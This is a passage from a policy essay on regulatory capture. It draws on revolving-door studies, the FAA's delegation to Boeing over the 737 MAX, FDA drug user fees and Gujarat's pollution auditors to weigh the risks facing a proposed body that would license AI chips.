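Suppose an official could earn an extra $600,000 over several years by moving to industry. Losing one firm's goodwill would cost the official at most about that amount multiplied by the firm's share of the suitable jobs. With twenty equal employers, the maximum is $30,000, and the actual loss would be smaller because the other nineteen would still be hiring. If a single chipmaker offers 70% of the jobs, the maximum rises to $420,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but a dominant employer could influence officials in this way without offering them anything.

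The chipmaker also would not need to say what it wanted, since officials could infer it from past hiring. De Chiara and Schwarz add that whistleblower protection does little against such an unspoken exchange, because there may be no agreement to reveal.

A chipmaker might well want to hire an engineer from the licensing body who had found a serious flaw in a licence check, but not one who had insisted on publishing or repairing it. An ambitious engineer would therefore have good reason to search hard for flaws and then give way to the chipmaker on whether to publish or repair them. Counting the flaws that engineers found would make the body look strict and would not reveal this leniency.

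Officers who handled applications from frontier developers would depend less on any one firm, because the developers compete for staff and an officer who was hard on one could hope for a job with another. But delaying a rival's licence could please a future employer as much as approving the employer's own. In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) examine the careers of 6,430 directors and executives at large US companies and argue that rules on later employment should vary with the agency and with where its officials go. By the same reasoning, firmware engineers and licence officers might need different rules even within one body.

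Eckstein and colleagues also want agencies to collect data on where their former staff work. A key-holding body could combine this data with its licence decisions to repeat Tabakovic and Wollmann's comparison, but it would struggle to reach a firm answer. If an officer had decided 100 applications from a company that later hired them, and the normal approval rate was 63%, chance alone could move the officer's rate by more than 9 points in either direction. A bias as large as the one at the patent office could easily go undetected in a single officer's record. Auditors would have to pool many officers' decisions over several years, or have a second officer decide a sample of the same applications without seeing the first decision.

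### Do cooling-off periods work?

Many governments require former officials to wait before they lobby their old agency or, more rarely, before they join a company they regulated. Tenekedjieva's study has some of the best evidence that such rules change behaviour in office. Twelve states changed their rules between 2000 and 2017, nearly always to make them stricter. The new laws generally covered all state officials or all heads of department, so legislators probably did not pass them in response to insurance commissioners' conduct.

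Commissioners who went on to join the industry carried out more examinations after the laws on later jobs became stricter. Their examinations of large insurers had been 4.1% less likely than other commissioners' to lead to corrected accounts, but that difference disappeared after the change. This suggests that they had been responding to the prospect of a job, because the laws should have made no difference if they were lenient by temperament. The evidence is less clear for examinations that commissioners called early. Corrections in those examinations also became more common under commissioners who never joined the industry, so something besides the laws may have been at work.

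Officials can also arrange their careers to escape a rule. The one-year federal ban on lobbying a former agency applies only to staff whose basic pay reaches a set threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined federal pay records from 2004 to 2021 and found unusually many staff just below the threshold in 35 agencies. They estimate that 31% of the staff in these agencies responded to the threshold, giving up about $11,000 a year to stay under it, for instance by passing up promotions. The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013, and its staff began clustering below the threshold only after the exemption ended. A key-holding body could avoid this by tying its restrictions to the decisions an official makes instead of to salary.

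Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with this clustering imposed fewer and lighter rules on business. They admit that other differences between the agencies might explain the result. The result also seems to conflict with Duchin and colleagues' finding that officials who change sides make more rules, although the first study compares agencies and the second compares individuals.

Even a clear change in behaviour may not benefit the public. Brancaccio and Kang (2025) studied state rules that restricted the jobs officials could take after helping to issue local government bonds. The bonds became simpler, which suggests that the banks selling them had lost some influence. But complex terms can give a government useful flexibility over repayment, so simpler bonds were not necessarily better for the government.

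### The cost to recruitment

A waiting period makes a public job less attractive to anyone who plans to leave it. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues measured this among US state legislators in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (2026). Laws requiring a waiting period cut the share of legislators who became lobbyists within a year of leaving office by 64%. They also reduced the average number of new candidates in a race from 0.92 to about 0.78, and moderates were especially likely to stay away. Legislators stand for election and often care strongly about a party or a cause, so the effect may be a different size for engineers.

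In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, abolishing the present restrictions on federal employees would raise recruitment by 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, gives 0.07% and almost 3%. Both sets of figures suggest that the present rules reduce leniency slightly and hardly affect recruitment. But these rules are mild. The one-year ban covers 2.2% of employees, and even they can join a regulated firm at once and advise it behind the scenes.

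A rule strict enough to worry a chip engineer would cost much more. Suppose a specialist expects to spend three years at the body and then take a job that pays $400,000 a year. If the law barred them from working for any chipmaker, cloud company or frontier developer for a year after leaving, and they could earn $150,000 elsewhere that year, they would lose $250,000. To make up for that, the body would have to pay them about $83,000 more for each year of service. Otherwise, it would tend to attract people with no prospect of an industry job, who might also be less able to find a flaw in a chip.

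Regulators already struggle to keep good staff. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who became bank regulators in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best educated left soonest. Tabakovic and Wollmann also worry about recruitment, and do not think their findings alone justify a cooling-off period. Heyes (2000), in *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Complexity*, argues on theoretical grounds that such periods often do more harm than good, and that capping what former regulators may charge for advice would be better.

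A ban on contact with the old agency would impose a much smaller burden than a ban on working in the industry, and most of the state laws in Tenekedjieva's study restricted lobbying or similar work. Those laws probably had an effect because many commissioners were lawyers who moved into government relations, where someone who cannot speak to the regulator is worth less. A chipmaker would hire a firmware engineer mainly to work on firmware, which the engineer could do from the first day without contacting the key-holding body, so a ban on contact would leave most of the reward in place.

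## Aircraft certification and Boeing

A key-holding body that could not hire enough engineers might let the chipmaker's engineers check the firmware on its behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new American aircraft design, has used such an arrangement, called delegated certification, for more than fifty years. Flying became much safer over that time. But after the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

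### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

Congress lets the FAA delegate because the agency has limited staff and because a manufacturer's engineers know their own product best. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate. Under the older American system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers, either company employees or independent consultants, who each dealt directly with a contact at the agency.

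In 2005 the FAA created a programme that authorises whole companies to act on its behalf and lets experienced companies choose the people who do so. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes the arrangement at Boeing, which appointed, supervised and paid about 1,500 FAA representatives. Boeing managers also handled most communication between the representatives and the agency's specialists. This saved the FAA from answering many separate questions but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach the regulator. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they stopped judging as the FAA would, and believed this check had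 gone.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, one for every 62 representatives, and only six of the engineers were senior. An engineer who worked 220 days a year and did nothing but oversee representatives could have given each one three and a half days a year. The engineers also had their own certification work on five families of Boeing aircraft.

The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX (32%). By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%). Such a high share was not unusual, since four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. The choice of tasks mattered more than the number. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA first kept the safety documents for the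 MAX's new flight-control software, then passed them to Boeing.

Industry also helped to widen the programme. In 2012, Congress told the FAA to work with manufacturers to improve certification, and the advisory committee that followed had co-chairs from the FAA and Boeing. The FAA responded to the committee's recommendations partly by expanding delegation.

### The software and the two crashes

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737, whose low wings left little room for them. The engines' size and position made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

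MCAS acted without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

A faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air plane in Indonesia on October 28, 2018. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power. The next day, MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

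On March 10, 2019, another false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada were among the authorities that grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13. A country that relied on the FAA's judgement alone would have kept the plane flying longer.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

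Boeing had evidence by 2012 that MCAS could be dangerous. In a simulator that year, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the system and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Several of the representatives acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

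In 2013 Boeing staff met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They warned in their notes that calling it a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS inside the company and to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An FAA representative agreed. Boeing later told the committee in a letter that staff had simply decided at the meeting to keep the name MCAS, and left out the part of the record about outsiders.

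Some representatives raised concerns within Boeing. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues explained the concerns away or made small adjustments, and the FAA did not hear of them.

On March 30, 2016, Boeing approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. The FAA officials who agreed to the request, and the office that oversaw Boeing, learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had changed because they had taken part in tests of it, but they did not tell the other offices.

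In most of these cases the representatives broke no rule, because they had no general duty to report their concerns. Pressure from their employer may also have kept them quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General in February 2021, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an old aircraft model.

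The House committee calls the FAA's weak oversight "regulatory capture", but that is too simple for the events around MCAS. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. A company that deceives a regulator has not necessarily captured it. But this was information capture, because the FAA had become so dependent on Boeing for facts that it was badly placed to notice when some were missing.

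### Managers who overruled their specialists

In some disputes over Boeing's aircraft, FAA specialists had the information they needed to understand the problem and objected in writing, but their own managers overruled them.

One dispute concerned the MAX's rudder cable, which fragments from a bursting engine could cut. A rule requires aircraft designers to limit the damage such fragments could do. In 1989 they cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show that the MAX met the rule without changing the design, and at least six specialists refused to endorse this approach. A panel of FAA engineers and managers agreed with the specialists in January 2017. The manager responsible decided for Boeing against the recommendation of at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts.

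A second dispute concerned the Boeing 787, whose wings contained copper foil to spread the current from a lightning strike. Boeing decided in 2018 that part of the foil was unnecessary and made about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office refused approval on February 22, 2019, because its experts feared the change would make the fuel more likely to ignite. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. One official told the committee's staff that Boeing had gamed the system, since by then it could argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars in scrapped wings. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, replied that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval.

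Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, who may be too cautious, and no accident has shown who was right about the cable or the foil. The 787's batteries are a clearer case. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that during certification a colleague had proposed enclosing the lithium batteries in steel. Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who rejected the proposal. In January 2013 batteries on two 787s produced fire and smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet. It then required a steel container similar to the one its engineer had proposed.

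The lightning case best fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because Boeing visibly acted and the decision shifted in its favor. But the case doesn't prove capture without evidence that the new wings were less safe than the law required.

A staff survey suggests that such cases damaged trust inside the FAA. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One person compared meetings with Boeing to joining "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

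### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily have done all this work itself. If each of Boeing's 1,500 representatives cost $200,000 a year with overheads, replacing them with federal employees would cost $300 million a year for one manufacturer. Finding the people would be even harder, because most engineers who understand Boeing's aircraft work for Boeing. Those who moved to the FAA would gradually lose touch with the newest designs.

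Delegation also coincided with an improvement in safety. In 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told foreign regulators in May 2019 that the system had carried seven billion passengers in ten years with one death.

That record is strong evidence that delegation can work, but weaker evidence for its post-2005 form, since airlines fly planes for decades and many of those in service were approved under the older system. Elwell also counted only US airlines, which left out all 346 people who had died on the MAX. The House committee thinks the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

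The FAA had only 24 engineers overseeing Boeing. Doubling their number would have cost about $5 million a year on the same assumption about pay, so a shortage of money does not explain the low staffing. In February 2017, unions representing the FAA's technical staff warned that the agency planned to cut its engineers' involvement in certification by 60% and rely more on audits afterwards. They argued that these audits were unlikely to find an unsafe design. The agency went ahead with its reorganisation that July.

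### The reforms, and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Companies still employ the representatives, but the FAA must now approve each new one and provide them with FAA advisers. The law bans companies from interfering with the representatives' work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft without a pilot's command. Under the law, the FAA cannot delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

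These rules address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but they depended on an agency that was still short of engineers, according to airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, whose audit found the shortage, also doubted that the FAA could reliably spot the next serious problem among Boeing's representatives. It made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all.

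Congress soon softened one of its own requirements. The MAX lacks the modern alerting system that other Boeing airliners use to help pilots rank several warnings at once. The FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that installing it would be impractical and too expensive. The 2020 law required any airliner certified after December 2022 to have such a system, and two versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline. Boeing could not have obtained an exemption from the FAA, so it lobbied Congress, which has authority over the agency. Congress exempted both versions in exchange for smaller safety improvements.

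Separately from the new law, the FAA took back some of Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates, which each finished plane needs before delivery, in addition to approval of its design. The agency took over these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after repeated quality problems (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 jets a month. A later inspector general's audit still found weaknesses in how the FAA identifies and resolves production problems, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

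In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said in July 2026 that the two had reached similar findings, and it let Boeing issue certificates for every MAX and 787. *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX* (Corry, 2026) gives the start date as July 20. The production limit had risen to 47 a month by then. FAA inspectors remain in Boeing's factories, where the agency wants them to look for defects earlier in production.

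Taking turns was a sensible test because it let the FAA compare Boeing's results with its own. But Boeing knew it was being tested and had a strong reason to be careful, so the results are weaker evidence of how it will behave after several years without a comparison. The test also didn't measure how well Boeing's representatives judge a new design.

### What a chipmaker would know that the body would not

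A chipmaker would have at least as great an advantage over a key-holding body as Boeing had over the FAA. In Petrie's design, the chipmaker writes and signs the firmware that checks each licence. It would probably also install the body's public key in every chip at the factory. Even if the body kept its licensing key secure, it might not know whether the chips enforced its decisions.

If the firmware contained a second public key left over from factory testing, the chips would accept licences from whoever held the matching private key, and the body's records would not reveal this. A later update could also weaken the licence check that the body had approved, while the release notes described the change as a minor addition to an existing function. If the chipmaker's employees certified updates on the body's behalf, they would face the same pressures as Boeing's representatives.

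Delegation would be riskier for chips than for aircraft. Boeing had strong reasons to avoid crashes, which lost it customers and led to a 20-month grounding. A chipmaker would lose much less from a weak licence check, and some customers might prefer one. Crashes are also obvious, whereas a chip that runs without a valid licence looks like any other working chip. Years without a known failure would therefore prove less about chip licensing than they do about aviation.

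The dispute over chip tracking shows how much a government can depend on the industry even to learn what is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act, still before Congress, as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the remark in its summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review.

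Foster has an interest in the bill, and by his own account Nvidia never put this in writing. The company did not respond to requests for comment. But other evidence supports him. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and largely built into Nvidia's chips already. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips.

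The association and Nvidia's representatives might both have been sincere. The association represents many companies, some of which may be less able than Nvidia to add tracking. Its letter may have been about a system that works reliably around the world, while Nvidia's engineers meant a basic check that a determined smuggler could defeat. But an official who had seen only the public statement would have been much more pessimistic about what the largest AI chipmaker could do. Foster, a former physicist who has designed computer chips, was unusually well equipped to ask. Few legislators or licensing officials could have had the same conversation.

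Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, with the licence verified before a chip could connect. The bill would come much closer to creating a key-holding body, and whoever drafted its technical standards would face a harder version of the same problem.

### What an in-house laboratory would need

A body that wanted to check the chipmaker's claims would need its own laboratory and the right to see more than finished products, starting with the firmware's source code, which engineers write and read. Chips run a translated version of this code, so the laboratory would also need the tools to do its own translation and confirm that the result matched what the chipmaker shipped. Otherwise the body might approve firmware that differed from what the chips ran.

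It would need the circuit designs for the parts of the chip that store keys, count computing time and control start-up. It should buy some of its test chips from ordinary customers, because a chipmaker could hand-pick the samples it supplies. Its engineers would need equipment to open chips and examine their circuits. They would also need equipment to disturb a chip's power supply at the exact moment it checks a licence, which can make a badly protected chip skip the check.

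Some of the most important evidence at Boeing was in a simulator result and internal emails, so access to designs would not have been enough. The laboratory would also need the chipmaker's test results, its list of known flaws, and any objections its engineers had raised. Those engineers should be free to contact the laboratory without going through a manager. The chipmaker would reasonably worry about its trade secrets, so the laboratory might have to keep the most sensitive files on computers with no outside connection. Inspecting those files only at the chipmaker's offices would be safer for the company, but would let it control when inspectors came and what they could take away.

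The cost would be modest. If a chipmaker issued 50 firmware updates a year and each took 30 working days to review, the work would take 1,500 days, or about seven engineers. New chip designs and other chipmakers' firmware would each require many more people. A laboratory of 40 specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $16 million a year before equipment. That is more than the whole allocation of the US AI testing centre, but only about 7% of what Congress gave BIS for 2026. Recruiting the specialists would be harder than funding them, for the reasons that apply to AI testers, and a laboratory with only a few experienced people could end up like the FAA's Boeing office.

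The laboratory could still delegate routine checks to the chipmaker if it repeated a random sample of them, without telling the chipmaker beforehand which ones. This would improve on the FAA's system of alternate weeks, in which Boeing knew whose turn it was. The laboratory would have to keep responsibility for the licence check, the installation of keys and any change to either.

The timing of the laboratory's approval would matter as much as its staff. It would need to approve the permanent parts of a design before production started, because no update could repair a flaw in read-only memory. A chipmaker that had already made a million chips with a flawed licence check could argue, as Boeing could with its 40 sets of wings, that rejecting them would be ruinously expensive.

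Review could also be too slow for urgent repairs. If criminals were exploiting a hole in the firmware, the chipmaker might want to release a fix within a day, and a six-week review would leave every customer exposed. The laboratory could allow the fix at once and finish its review afterwards, with the power to order a replacement. But the chipmaker would usually decide which repairs to call urgent, and the laboratory would need to know the firmware well enough to disagree.

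## Drug review fees and a pollution audit experiment

The FAA used Boeing's employees to check Boeing's aircraft. A key-holding body could instead keep its checkers separate from the chip industry, but it would still depend on the industry's money if chip owners paid for its licensing officers or hired the auditors who inspected their data centres. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has charged drug companies for its reviews since 1992. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and a randomised experiment tested what happened when they could no longer do so.

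### How drug user fees work

In the 1980s the FDA had too few reviewers for the applications it received. Companies lost sales while they waited, and patients, especially people with AIDS, protested that people were dying because of the delays. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) let the agency charge companies fees in return for promising faster reviews.

A drug company pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval and then an annual fee for each approved product. In fiscal year 2025, an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million and the annual fee was just over $400,000, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. User fees of various kinds provide about half of the FDA's budget, and in recent years they have covered roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

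The law determines how much the FDA should raise in fees each year, and the agency sets its rates to match, so approving another drug mostly spreads the same total over more products instead of bringing in more money. Congress also wanted to stop fees from replacing taxpayer funding. American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* describes a "trigger" under which the FDA may collect fees only if Congress keeps the agency's taxpayer funding above a set level.

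The FDA's authority to charge the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates a "commitment letter" with the industry that lists what it will do with the money and how quickly. The main targets are to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of urgent ones within six. For entirely new drugs, these periods now begin about two months after the company applies. No law requires the FDA to meet its targets, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To* points out. But if the agency misses them, it has to explain why to the companies whose support it needs for the next renewal.

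The fee deals also initially let the FDA spend the money only on reviewing drugs before approval, not on watching for side effects afterwards. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and removed most of it in 2007. A chip levy reserved for processing licences could similarly leave a key-holding body with plenty of licensing officers and hardly anyone to investigate smuggling.

### The renewal due in 2027

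The current agreement, the seventh, expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA began work on the eighth with a public meeting in July 2025. *BIO 2026* (Orelli, 2026) reports that reaching a deal took 127 negotiating sessions. The technical talks had ended by mid-May 2026, and on August 14 the agency published the proposed letter, which covers fiscal years 2028 to 2032. Public comments closed on October 16, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that an FDA official does not expect the midterm elections to affect the renewal.

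The industry won at least one clear concession. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug on people overseas. By April the two sides were instead discussing a $2 million discount for companies that ran those trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The concession shows that the companies have bargaining power, but the penalty was meant to bring research to the United States and had little to do with drug safety.

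Patients and consumers have a weaker position. The FDA consults their groups in separate meetings, while the trade group BIO describes itself as "a lead industry negotiator" in AZBio's *FDA Takes The Next Step In The PDUFA VIII Process*. After the negotiations had closed, patient and consumer groups requested short briefings on the technical material and asked whether the agency would publish its proposed changes to the law. According to FDA minutes, staff agreed to consider both requests. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts this kind of imbalance.

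RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals, program enhancements in commitment letter* reports that the new letter keeps the existing review targets. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first deal in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the last and to include less hiring. If the number of applications does not fall, reviewers could face the same deadlines with less help. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the letter would also let the FDA extend a deadline once at its own discretion, which could relieve some of that pressure.

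### What the fees bought

The FDA now reviews new drugs much faster than it did in 1992, when a review took more than 29 months on average. The median approval now takes 12 months for a standard application and eight for an urgent one. These figures come from *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter in favour of renewal from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. According to the same letter, 70% of new medicines used to reach patients abroad first, whereas about 70% now win approval first in the United States.

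The Chamber attributes the whole change to the fee programme. Much of it probably came from hiring, since the number of reviewers rose by 77% in the programme's first eight years. In a 2003 study, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who later devised the test for capture with Moss, and his colleagues found that more staff meant faster reviews, whatever the source of the money. Congress could therefore have achieved much of the same speed by using taxes to hire staff, though for years it had chosen not to.

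Faster approval helps patients if the drugs are good. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access under the programme had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients had lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Both estimates depend on strong assumptions about what each drug was worth to patients, but the gap between them is large.

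### Approvals just before the deadline

Critics warned from the start that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, looked for evidence of harm in the timing of approvals. They collected approval times for new drugs since 1950, long before deadlines existed. After 1992, approvals began to bunch in the last weeks before a deadline.

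They then compared drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the first group. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label, were 4.4 times as high. The odds that a company would stop selling at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high.

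Safety withdrawals are rare, so the first of these estimates is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were eventually withdrawn, the central estimate would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10% for drugs approved close to the deadline, with a range of under 3% to about 36%.

Three FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not show a significant link. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data but stood by their main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and different co-authors published a fuller analysis, which again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggested that the rush cut short the last stage of discussion, when reviewers decide how to warn doctors about risks.

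Independent evidence supports this. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to their deadline later had safety problems, including new warnings and withdrawals, at 1.9 times the rate of the others. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than average, so speed alone is unlikely to be the cause, although the safest drugs may simply have been reviewed fastest.

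Difficult cases may also explain part of the deadline effect. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, while they debate a doubtful one until the last week. The doubtful drug might cause problems later however long the review took. The deadline would still matter if it pushed reviewers to approve some of these drugs, but none of the studies could test this by assigning deadlines at random.

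Approvals also bunch around informal deadlines that companies did not negotiate. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) found that drug regulators approve unusually many drugs in December and at the end of each month. Patients later reported more serious side effects from those drugs. Staff therefore seem to make worse decisions when they hurry to finish reviews, regardless of who pays their salaries.

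### Aduhelm and the agency's reputation

On June 7, 2021, the last day of its extended review period, the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. It later reported that, with more data, one of them showed a small benefit at a high dose. Ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted against treating that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency still approved the drug because it removed a protein from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

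FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen. In December 2022, two House committees reported at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between them in the year from July 2019. The true number is unknown because staff did not keep proper records of every contact. The agency and the company had also written a joint briefing document for the FDA's advisers, which made it harder for the advisers to see where FDA reviewers disagreed with Biogen. One FDA statistician thought the evidence was too weak.

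The FDA said that it had based its decision on the science and that frequent contact with companies was part of its job. The fee agreements encourage such contact by setting targets for how quickly the agency must meet companies that ask, and the proposed new letter adds two more kinds of meeting about factories. A company that learns early what reviewers want can avoid wasting years on a badly designed trial. With Aduhelm, however, the officials who judged the company's case had also helped build it.

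No evidence has emerged that anyone at the FDA approved Aduhelm to protect the fees. Patient groups had pleaded for approval, and some officials believed that people with a fatal disease should be able to take the risk. Cultural capture is a more plausible explanation than money, since staff who had spent a year helping Biogen rescue its results may have found it hard to go back to doubting them.

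Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA has stayed more independent than simple theories of capture predict because it depends on its reputation. Doctors, scientists, patients, courts and Congress watch its decisions, and much of its authority comes from their belief that it is careful. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey resisted repeated pressure from a company to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in countries that allowed it. Congress strengthened the agency's powers soon afterwards. Drug companies also benefit from a strict FDA, because its approval persuades doctors to prescribe their products.

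Aduhelm supports part of this argument. The FDA's reputation did not prevent the approval, but others did not simply defer to the agency. Some large hospitals refused to give the drug, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, paid for it only in clinical trials. Biogen discontinued Aduhelm in 2024.

A new key-holding body would have no such reputation to defend and would find it hard to build one. Outside scientists could examine Biogen's trial results, but the evidence for a chip licence would mostly be confidential. Doctors and insurers could also limit the use of Aduhelm after its approval, whereas a chip licence would take effect without any similar check.

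### How Gujarat's auditors misreported pollution

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, sample waste water and chimney gas, and report to the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict because auditors needed recertification every two years, could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates for false reports.

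By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. So many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

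Independent engineers checked the auditors' reports by measuring the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely put a factory within the limit. Most of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low readings.

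### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board on a two-year experiment that covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the factories for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
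2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

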